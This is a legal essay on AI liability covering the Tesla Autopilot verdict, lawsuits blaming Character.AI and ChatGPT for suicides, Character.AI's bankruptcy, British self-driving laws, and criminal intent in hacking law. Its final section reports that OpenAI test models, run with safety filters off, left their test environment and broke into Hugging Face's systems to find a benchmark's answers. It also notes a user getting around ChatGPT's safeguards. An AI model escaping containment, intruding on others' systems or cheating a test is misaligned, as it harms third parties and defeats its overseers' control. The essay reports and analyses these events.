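Florida courts use two tests for design defects, and a claimant can rely on either. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The test is easy to apply to an exploding soda bottle but harder to apply to driving software, because few people have a clear idea of what a car should do about a truck parked beyond the end of the road.

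Drivers' expectations of Autopilot may come largely from Tesla's publicity, which is why the claimants emphasized it. Tesla had said in a partly staged video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

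There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. Publicity that could not support the misrepresentation claim could still help to show that the design was defective, because the test for a defect concerns an ordinary consumer.

Tesla replied that no ordinary consumer expects a car to stop while the driver is pressing the accelerator, or to do something no other car can do. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but a less convincing one to the complaint that Autopilot had encouraged McGee to stop paying attention.

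For new technology, the consumer expectation test also allows a company that promises little to sell a more dangerous system than one that promises a lot. Yet the people a car hits may never have seen its advertising.

The second test, risk-utility, avoids some of these problems by comparing designs. Under the Restatement (Third), the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed and that omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The Restatement makes this the main test for design defects, but Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectation test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015).

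In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's emergency braking system ignores vehicles outside the car's own lane. A more sensitive setting would prevent ten crashes a year that cost $2 million each, saving $20 million. It would also make cars brake for things that are not there, causing 20 minor collisions a year at $300,000 each, or $6 million. If the change costs $4 million a year to develop and maintain, society is $10 million a year better off, and the claimant has a reasonable alternative design. But if the false alarms caused 70 collisions, they would cost $21 million, and the new setting would do more harm than good. Tesla made a similar argument at trial, saying that braking for objects outside the lane would cause accidents and teach drivers to ignore warnings.

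Someone injured by an error the system learned in training may be unable to supply these numbers. The alternative design is often a network trained on different data, and nobody knows how it would behave until someone trains and tests it. Extra training that helps a network recognize trucks, for example, may make it worse at recognizing cyclists. The claimant's experts would need the company's data and a lot of computing power to train and test the alternative.

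Even establishing which part of a system failed can be difficult. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the claimants, thought the car had malfunctioned, since it detected obstacles and did not respond to them. But she could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not control the brakes.

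Tesla also relied on tests by its expert, Ryan Harrington, who tried the collision warnings and emergency braking of a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. In the later rounds, the cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at night at about the speed McGee was driving. Tesla argued that no car sold that year could have prevented the crash. Bloom excluded an earlier round, run in daylight at 25 miles per hour, because it was too different from the accident. She allowed the later rounds, although the test cars' driver-assistance features were switched off. The tests support Tesla on emergency braking, but they have no bearing on whether McGee should have been able to use Autopilot where the crash happened.

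### Permitted roads and driver monitoring

The claimants also attacked two features that a jury could judge without knowing how a neural network reaches its decisions. The first was where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road where pedestrians were common. The claimants could point to an alternative design already on sale, Cadillac's Super Cruise, which would not switch on outside approved roads.

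Tesla replied that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it in this way. The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its manufacturer had more reason to limit the roads where the system worked. Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the product was made, which protects a company from comparison with later inventions. But common practice is not the same as what companies are able to do. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

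The second feature was driver monitoring. Autopilot checked whether a driver's hands were on the wheel and, after repeated warnings, locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. McGee had received 23 of these lockouts, or "strikeouts", in three months. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on. On the night of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist who testified for the claimants, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements.

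I think this is the claimants' best argument about the design. The car already counted strikeouts, so a longer lockout would probably have required little more than a software change. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, but he was looking at the floor, which also shows the sensor's limits.

The claimants still had to show that a better design would have prevented the crash. Their experts admitted that McGee might have dropped his phone and reached for it even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign. Cummings had no study showing that people with Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, but Bloom ruled that an accident can have several legal causes and that jurors could find that Autopilot had made him complacent. That is plausible, since a driver who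 has to steer has a stronger reason to look up, but it is an inference about one man's behavior.

### Warnings

On the warning claim, Tesla relied on the rule that manufacturers do not have to warn people about obvious dangers. It argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous, and its name and publicity could have given people the impression that it was safe.

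Messages on the car's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They did not mention injury or death, so Bloom regarded them as instructions, which are not enough to satisfy the duty to warn. The owner's manual did mention death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning usually defeats a claim that its wording was inadequate, because better wording would have made no difference. But the manual was electronic, and Cummings testified that it was hard to find on the touchscreen. Bloom left the jury to decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it.

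The ruling means a clear warning may not help developers of other driving software if users are unlikely to see it. It also gives those developers a reason to make sure their advertising does not contradict the manual.

### Punitive damages and what Tesla knew

The claimants could win compensation without proving what anyone at Tesla knew, but punitive damages depend on a state of mind. Florida law requires "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct requires actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone. Gross negligence requires conduct so reckless that it amounts to a conscious disregard for people's safety. In cases about cars, Florida courts compare the necessary recklessness to the mens rea required for criminal manslaughter.

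Software cannot consciously disregard anything, and the claimants relied on what people at Tesla had learned and done. After an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It sent its report to Tesla and five other companies, and Tesla did not respond. The claimants argued that Tesla had put off making changes so that its cars could keep collecting data. Bloom ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find recklessness, because Tesla had received the warning and was able to restrict the roads on which Autopilot could be used, but had refused to.

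Gervais and Nay recommend a similar approach for criminal law, which is to examine what people knew when they decided to release a system. It was enough if people at Tesla knew that drivers were misusing Autopilot in ways likely to kill someone, even if nobody there foresaw McGee's dropped phone.

In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another case about a fatal accident, a Florida appeals court had recently refused, on similar evidence, to let the claimant seek punitive damages. It found no evidence that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or serious injury, and noted that they met industry standards. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because she had evidence of what Tesla knew and of what it and other manufacturers could have done. Tesla replied that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same, and that Bloom had later kept the Safety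 Board's conclusions from the jury and ruled Tesla's marketing irrelevant to punitive damages. That left evidence about how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to accidents. *Banner* makes the punitive award the most vulnerable part of the verdict, although two courts can reasonably disagree about what Tesla knew if they have seen different evidence.

Like the scienter rule, punitive damages may discourage companies from investigating, since Tesla's records of McGee's strikeouts helped the claimants. The effect is weaker here because the claimants also accused Tesla of failing to study whether drivers followed its instructions. If a jury can treat a failure to investigate as part of gross negligence, a company that avoids investigating could still face punitive damages.

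### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending as of the latest filings in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

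Much of what Tesla would pay depends on a dispute over how to calculate Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation "awarded" to the claimant. If that means the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million, and the jury's $200 million is well within it. Tesla argues that the claimants were awarded only its own share, $42.57 million, which would lower the limit to $127.71 million. Otherwise, it says, a company 1 percent responsible for losses of $300,000 would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive damages to compensation in this case. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each scenario, in millions of dollars, if its share of the compensation stayed the same.

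| Result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | 42.57 | 200.00 | 242.57 |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | 42.57 | 127.71 | 170.28 |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share | 42.57 | 42.57 | 85.14 |
| No punitive damages | 42.57 | 0 | 42.57 |

Business groups have supported Tesla. The Chamber of Commerce objects to making manufacturers adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes that the jury blamed the driver more than the company. The driver's greater blame is a good reason to reduce Tesla's share of the compensation, as the jury did, but it does not settle whether Tesla's own conduct was reckless. Florida's legislature considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and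 to allow punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026.

### Britain's rules for cars that drive themselves

McGee was still the driver because Autopilot required him to watch the road. When a car needs no supervision, the person in the driving seat may not have been careless, in which case a victim would have to prove that the car was defective. Britain has passed two laws for such cars.

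Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim. The victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, but receives less if partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A policy can exclude an owner's own injuries if they resulted from failing to install a software update that the owner knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, but the insurer must still pay other victims.

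The Act would not have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot needed a human to monitor it. If a covered car had hit the Tahoe, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family could have claimed from its insurer without arguing about permitted roads or driver monitoring, and without waiting more than six years for a verdict. The insurer would have faced those arguments if it wanted Tesla to reimburse it. An insurer can afford experts more easily than most victims, and it may see many accidents involving the same software. But if insurers decide that such lawsuits cost too much, manufacturers will have less reason to fix their software, unless higher premiums put off buyers.

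The second law, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, deals mainly with regulation and criminal liability. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to control an authorized car but is not controlling it while its self-driving feature is on. This person cannot be convicted of offenses that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This protection has exceptions, such as when the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other responsibilities, such as having insurance.

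SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The Act relies mostly on regulatory penalties for bad driving by the car and keeps criminal offenses for matters such as giving regulators false safety information, although Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes criminal liability as passing from the user to the self-driving entity. The Act also allows the government to restrict marketing terms that could mislead people about what a car can do, which might include names like "Autopilot".

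The 2018 Act is in force, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), but much of the 2024 Act is not. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* reports. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to June 11, 2026, marked the user-in-charge's immunity as not yet in force.

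## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and whether software is a product

Chatbots are harder to classify than cars, and American courts have mainly considered whether they are products in lawsuits by families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide. The first important ruling came in a case against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people chat with characters based on celebrities, fictional figures or other users' ideas.

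Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on February 28, 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Google rehired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations, which she had to assume were true. According to Garcia, her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He mostly chatted with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of their messages were romantic or sexual. He withdrew to his room and quit the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his problems to social media. In his last exchange, he wrote to a character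 about coming "home" to her, and the reply urged him to do it.

Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 Conway dismissed one of them and let the rest proceed.

### The app and the ideas in it

In Florida, strict product liability applies only to a "product", a word the state's courts have never fully defined. The older Restatement gives tangible examples, such as a car and a chair. The newer one adds things like electricity, if people distribute and use them much as they do tangible goods.

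Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims that video games, a film and websites had led a user to kill people. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court allowed a product liability claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver who had allegedly been distracted by the company's app. That claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

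Conway made the same distinction. Garcia complained about the app's design, saying that it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters seem human. She also complained about content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on "ideas or expressions within the app". Conway thought the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

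This distinction works well for age checks, which an engineer can describe without quoting any conversation. It works less well for human mannerisms. Garcia objected to the moving dots that imitate a person typing, which are part of the interface, and to characters' use of "Uhm", which is part of the output. A chatbot's training shapes nearly everything it writes, so a good lawyer can turn almost any complaint about a message into a complaint about training or filters. Courts would leave little of the exception for ideas if they always accepted this argument, but if they never did, developers would escape product liability for the part of the design most likely to hurt someone. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the claimant can identify a design change that would have made a class of conversations safer, such as blocking romantic role-play with minors.

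Even when a design defect is clear, the plaintiff must show that it caused the harm. App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024, so an age check that enforced this rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have had to show that a reasonable design would have excluded older children too, or given them a more restricted version.

### What changes with the label

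If a chatbot is a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence. A developer might test a companion chatbot as thoroughly as any careful company would and still miss a fault that weakens its safeguards after several hours of conversation. A family harmed by that fault would lose a negligence claim because nobody was careless. If the chatbot is a product, the family could still win under the consumer expectation test, which Florida has kept. This classification matters less where courts use only the risk-utility test, because that test is close to negligence.

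Whether software is a product also affects which companies a family can sue. Product liability extends to the makers of defective components, and Conway let Garcia argue that Google was one of them. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google had supplied technology and computing power that the app could not exist without. Google's spokesperson José Castañeda strongly disagreed with the ruling and said that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", as MarketBeat reports.

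The case for calling a chatbot a product is that a company designs it once and distributes it to millions of people who cannot inspect it. The company is best placed to find the chatbot's faults and can spread the cost of injuries through the price, such as the $9.99 a month charged for Character.AI's premium version. Much the same reasons led courts to develop strict liability for mass-produced goods.

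Supporters of the service label argue that using a chatbot is more like talking to an adviser than buying a chair, because the chatbot runs on the company's servers and writes a new reply to each user. A human therapist who gives harmful advice is liable only for carelessness, and it seems odd to treat a program more strictly for the same words. But a therapist needs a license and sees one patient at a time, while a single fault in a chatbot can affect every user, which weakens the comparison. A stronger argument for the service label is that developers who face strict liability for words may stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all, even with people whom the conversation would help.

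Other legal systems have also had to choose whether to treat software as a product or a service. The Hangzhou court called a chatbot a service, while the European Union has decided to count software as a product.

### Duty and knowledge

Negligence requires a duty of care, and the defendants said they owed Setzer none. In Florida, people generally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged such a risk, since she said the defendants knew about the dangers when they released the app.

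For some claims, Garcia had to allege more than a foreseeable risk. Google could be liable for aiding Character Technologies only if it actually knew about the wrongdoing. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier language model that the two founders had worked on, and Conway thought this was enough for the aiding claim to continue.

Another claim relied on a Florida statute against intentionally simulating sexual activity online in view of a child under 16. A program wrote the messages, so a court would eventually have had to decide whose intention counted. The two sides instead argued about whether the messages simulated sexual activity, and Conway let the claim proceed without discussing intention.

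The claim she dismissed, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed because there had been no physical contact and the conduct was not directed at Garcia or carried out in her presence. These reasons were unrelated to anyone's state of mind.

### The free speech defense

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had once done for young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the words a language model produces express anything. She also cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves decisions about content to an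 AI tool makes any expressive choice itself.

The lack of a mind behind a chatbot's words helps the developer in American defamation cases, because nobody knew the words were false, but it helped the claimant in this case, because it was unclear whether any person had chosen to express the words.

The free speech organization FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. I think FIRE is right to worry about a rule that chatbot output is never speech. Readers can value an argument whoever or whatever wrote it, and such a rule might let a government forbid chatbots from criticizing it. But Conway left the question open. Even if the output is speech, a court could hold a company liable for something like a missing age check.

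FIRE also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal a ruling like this immediately. On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case ended before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had contributed to Setzer's death. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early wins like Conway's order might give other claimants "false hope".

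### When a person's own act comes in between

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Exceptions include cases where the defendant had custody of the person or where the suicide was a foreseeable result of the wrong. Claims against chatbot companies depend on the second exception.

A company can argue that the person was already ill. Setzer's therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and a lawyer could say that his distress led him to the app rather than being caused by it. The company can add that no employee read his messages, and that a phrase like "come home" is ambiguous even to a human reader. It can also object that a duty to step in would force it to monitor private conversations, and perhaps to report many people who are in no danger.

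Another good argument for the defense is that suicides among a chatbot's users do not show that the chatbot caused them. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has ten million users with the same rate, about 1,400 of them will die by suicide in a year even if it has no effect on anyone.

But the same arithmetic can hide real harm. Suppose a bad design adds 600 deaths, for a total of 2,000. On these figures alone, there is only a 30 percent chance that the design caused any particular death, and a civil claimant must show that it more likely than not did. Families therefore need evidence about the individual, and chat logs are unusually detailed evidence of what someone was reading and writing in the days before a death.

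The chatbot also does not need to be the only cause. If a design is defective because it fails to protect users in a suicidal crisis, a suicide is what a better design should have made less likely, so it would make little sense for the suicide to excuse the defect. This argument is the families' best answer, although it assumes that the company had a duty to protect such users. It is stronger for a child than for an adult, because courts are more reluctant to attribute an adult's choices to someone else.

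Apportionment of fault could still defeat a claim. Under a 2023 change to Florida law, a claimant more than half at fault generally recovers nothing, so a company would have a strong incentive to blame the person who died.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but nobody intervened. They later also alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm conversations before his death.

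OpenAI denies responsibility. It answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had got around the safeguards, and that OpenAI's terms required minors to have a parent's consent to use the service.

A classifier can flag a message as dangerous without any employee seeing it, so if only human awareness counts, OpenAI may not have "known" about Adam. In a negligence claim, the jury can instead ask what a reasonable company would have done with the flags. The allegation that OpenAI weakened its rules concerns decisions by people, so if the Raines could prove it, it would be more useful than the flags for seeking punitive damages.

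Many similar claims have followed. A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three more cases, one about the death of a 15-year-old and the others about harm to users' mental health. By December 1 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

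The chain of causation is longer when a user harms somebody else. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI should win if foreseeability means predicting this particular attack, but its argument is much weaker if foreseeability means expecting that some users will discuss violent plans. The court would then have to decide what precautions a reasonable company takes.

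Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

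A state that sues a company for deceiving the public can avoid much of the dispute over causation, because it can usually win by showing that the company's statements were misleading, without proving that they led to a particular death. But any penalties would normally go to the state, so families who want compensation still need their own lawsuits.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Even if a family has a strong claim, the company may be unable to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its business. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

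Character.AI attributed its bankruptcy filing to its high costs as well as "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The article also reports, from the chief executive's declaration, that monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025. In August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

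A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with claims then usually join its other unsecured creditors, who get paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $30 million is left for unsecured creditors who are owed $150 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million claim would get $2 million.

The actual figures are not yet known. Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a license and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing on both sales is due on December 7 and 8. The two bids total slightly more than $50 million, but if losses continued at the August rate, Character.ai would lose more than $20 million between its bankruptcy filing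 and the planned closing at the end of December. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the court would treat the lawsuits.

Claimants probably cannot hold the new owner liable. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction also requires a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

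This arrangement can also benefit claimants. A buyer would pay less for a business that came with an unknown number of lawsuits, so selling it free of those claims leaves more money for existing creditors, including injured users. People who connect an injury with the app only after the money is gone are the most likely to lose out. The new owner would still be liable for harm it causes by running the platform after the sale.

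The sale also affects evidence. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have intervened. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data behind its models. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects their privacy, but their chats may be the best proof of what happened to them, so someone will have to preserve the records for any families who still want to sue.

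A defendant's bankruptcy makes claims against other companies more valuable. Google can afford to pay damages, and Conway's ruling on component makers gave Garcia a way to seek them from it. Without such a co-defendant, strict liability puts little pressure on a start-up that is nearly judgment-proof.

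## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion

The chatbots in the suicide cases were already on the market. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human directed the break-in. A person who did this deliberately would probably have committed a crime, but hacking offenses generally require intent or knowledge, and it is not clear that anyone at OpenAI had either.

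OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models were working on ExploitGym, a test that gives an AI agent hundreds of real software flaws to exploit, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to find the limit of what the models could do. The models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

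Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and told law enforcement. Hugging Face later said that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

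On July 21, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruder. A week later, it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI released a longer, more damaging report on August 26, and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* summarizes its timeline. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission but did not understand the implications. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, and the agents got into Hugging Face between July 10 and 12. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

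OpenAI said in its July statement that its own security team discovered the activity, but California's attorney general alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In both versions, the intrusion was over before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offenses apply to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish noted in *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026) that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

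OpenAI's staff wanted the models to attack computers, but only the ones in the test. Similarly, someone who fires at a target on a shooting range and hits a neighbor beyond the wall may have been careless, but did not intend to shoot anyone. Nothing that OpenAI or Hugging Face has disclosed suggests that an employee wanted the models to enter Hugging Face or knew that they were almost certain to.

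The company's own guilt depends on the same facts. American federal courts usually convict a corporation by attributing to it a crime that an employee committed on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts do not treat a model as an employee, so if no human employee committed the crime, there is nothing to attribute to the company.

Cohen and colleagues think recklessness might be enough. One of the Act's offenses covers a person who "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and any connection to outside networks could be reckless. But in that offense, recklessness applies only to the damage. The person must first have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization, so recklessly letting a model break into it is not enough.

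In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Act's rule about access, so that careless or mistaken entry would not be a federal crime. The Act lets victims sue, but only over a violation of its criminal provisions, so Hugging Face would have to prove the same intent as a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof.

The best-known precedent on runaway software is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying worm in November 1988 to show how poorly networked computers were secured. He had tried to keep it from slowing them down, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris argued that he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the government only had to prove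 that he intended the unauthorized access.

Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the worm spread without further instructions from its creator. However, Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers, and only the amount of damage surprised him. OpenAI had tried to keep its models away from other people's computers, so the access itself surprised the company, and the law requires the access to be intentional.

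Their other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness. A federal court in Georgia let a car owner sue under the Act over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged the car. Porsche meant to send the update, even if it didn't want to damage anything.

In a more recent dispute, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords, and allegedly kept doing so after Amazon withdrew permission. A federal court found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, but that order was on hold during an appeal as of July 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). The court did not ask whether a human had directed each visit to Amazon, but Perplexity knew where its agent was going and that Amazon objected. OpenAI would have been in a similar position if an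 employee had seen the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue.

The law firm Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. A user may tell an agent to hack someone, give it a vague goal that it pursues by hacking, or authorize a limited task that it exceeds in a way nobody anticipated. The firm suggests that in the second situation, a court might find the necessary knowledge or intent if the intrusion was foreseeable enough. That would go too far, because what a reasonable person would have foreseen is a test for negligence. A court that treated foreseeability as proof of intent could imprison people for carelessness, which Congress wrote the law to exclude.

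British law has a similar gap. The basic offense in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorized access. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious damage to computers should be a separate offense. Such a law would cover decisions that OpenAI's staff made, such as leaving off the filters and restarting the tests. It would also have to protect ordinary security research, which often involves running dangerous programs in isolation.

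### Finding a human mind behind the act

Courts have several ways to find knowledge or intent when no single person had it at the moment of the act. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), for example, Singapore's highest court looked at what a programmer knew when he wrote a program.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a computer program to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market data. B2C2's program then sold ether, a digital currency, for about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Its programmer had set ten as a backup price for when the program lacked the market data to calculate one. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known, or should have known, about it.

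No human at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, so four of the five judges examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price, and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for canceling them.

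This method suited B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, so the same inputs always led to the same output, and the programmer had chosen the price himself. No engineer wrote an instruction to enter Hugging Face. A court could still ask what the people who trained the models and set up the test knew at the time. They knew that the models were good at hacking and were running without their usual filters. Knowing of that danger can support a finding of recklessness or negligence, but it does not establish that they knew the models would enter a particular company's computers.

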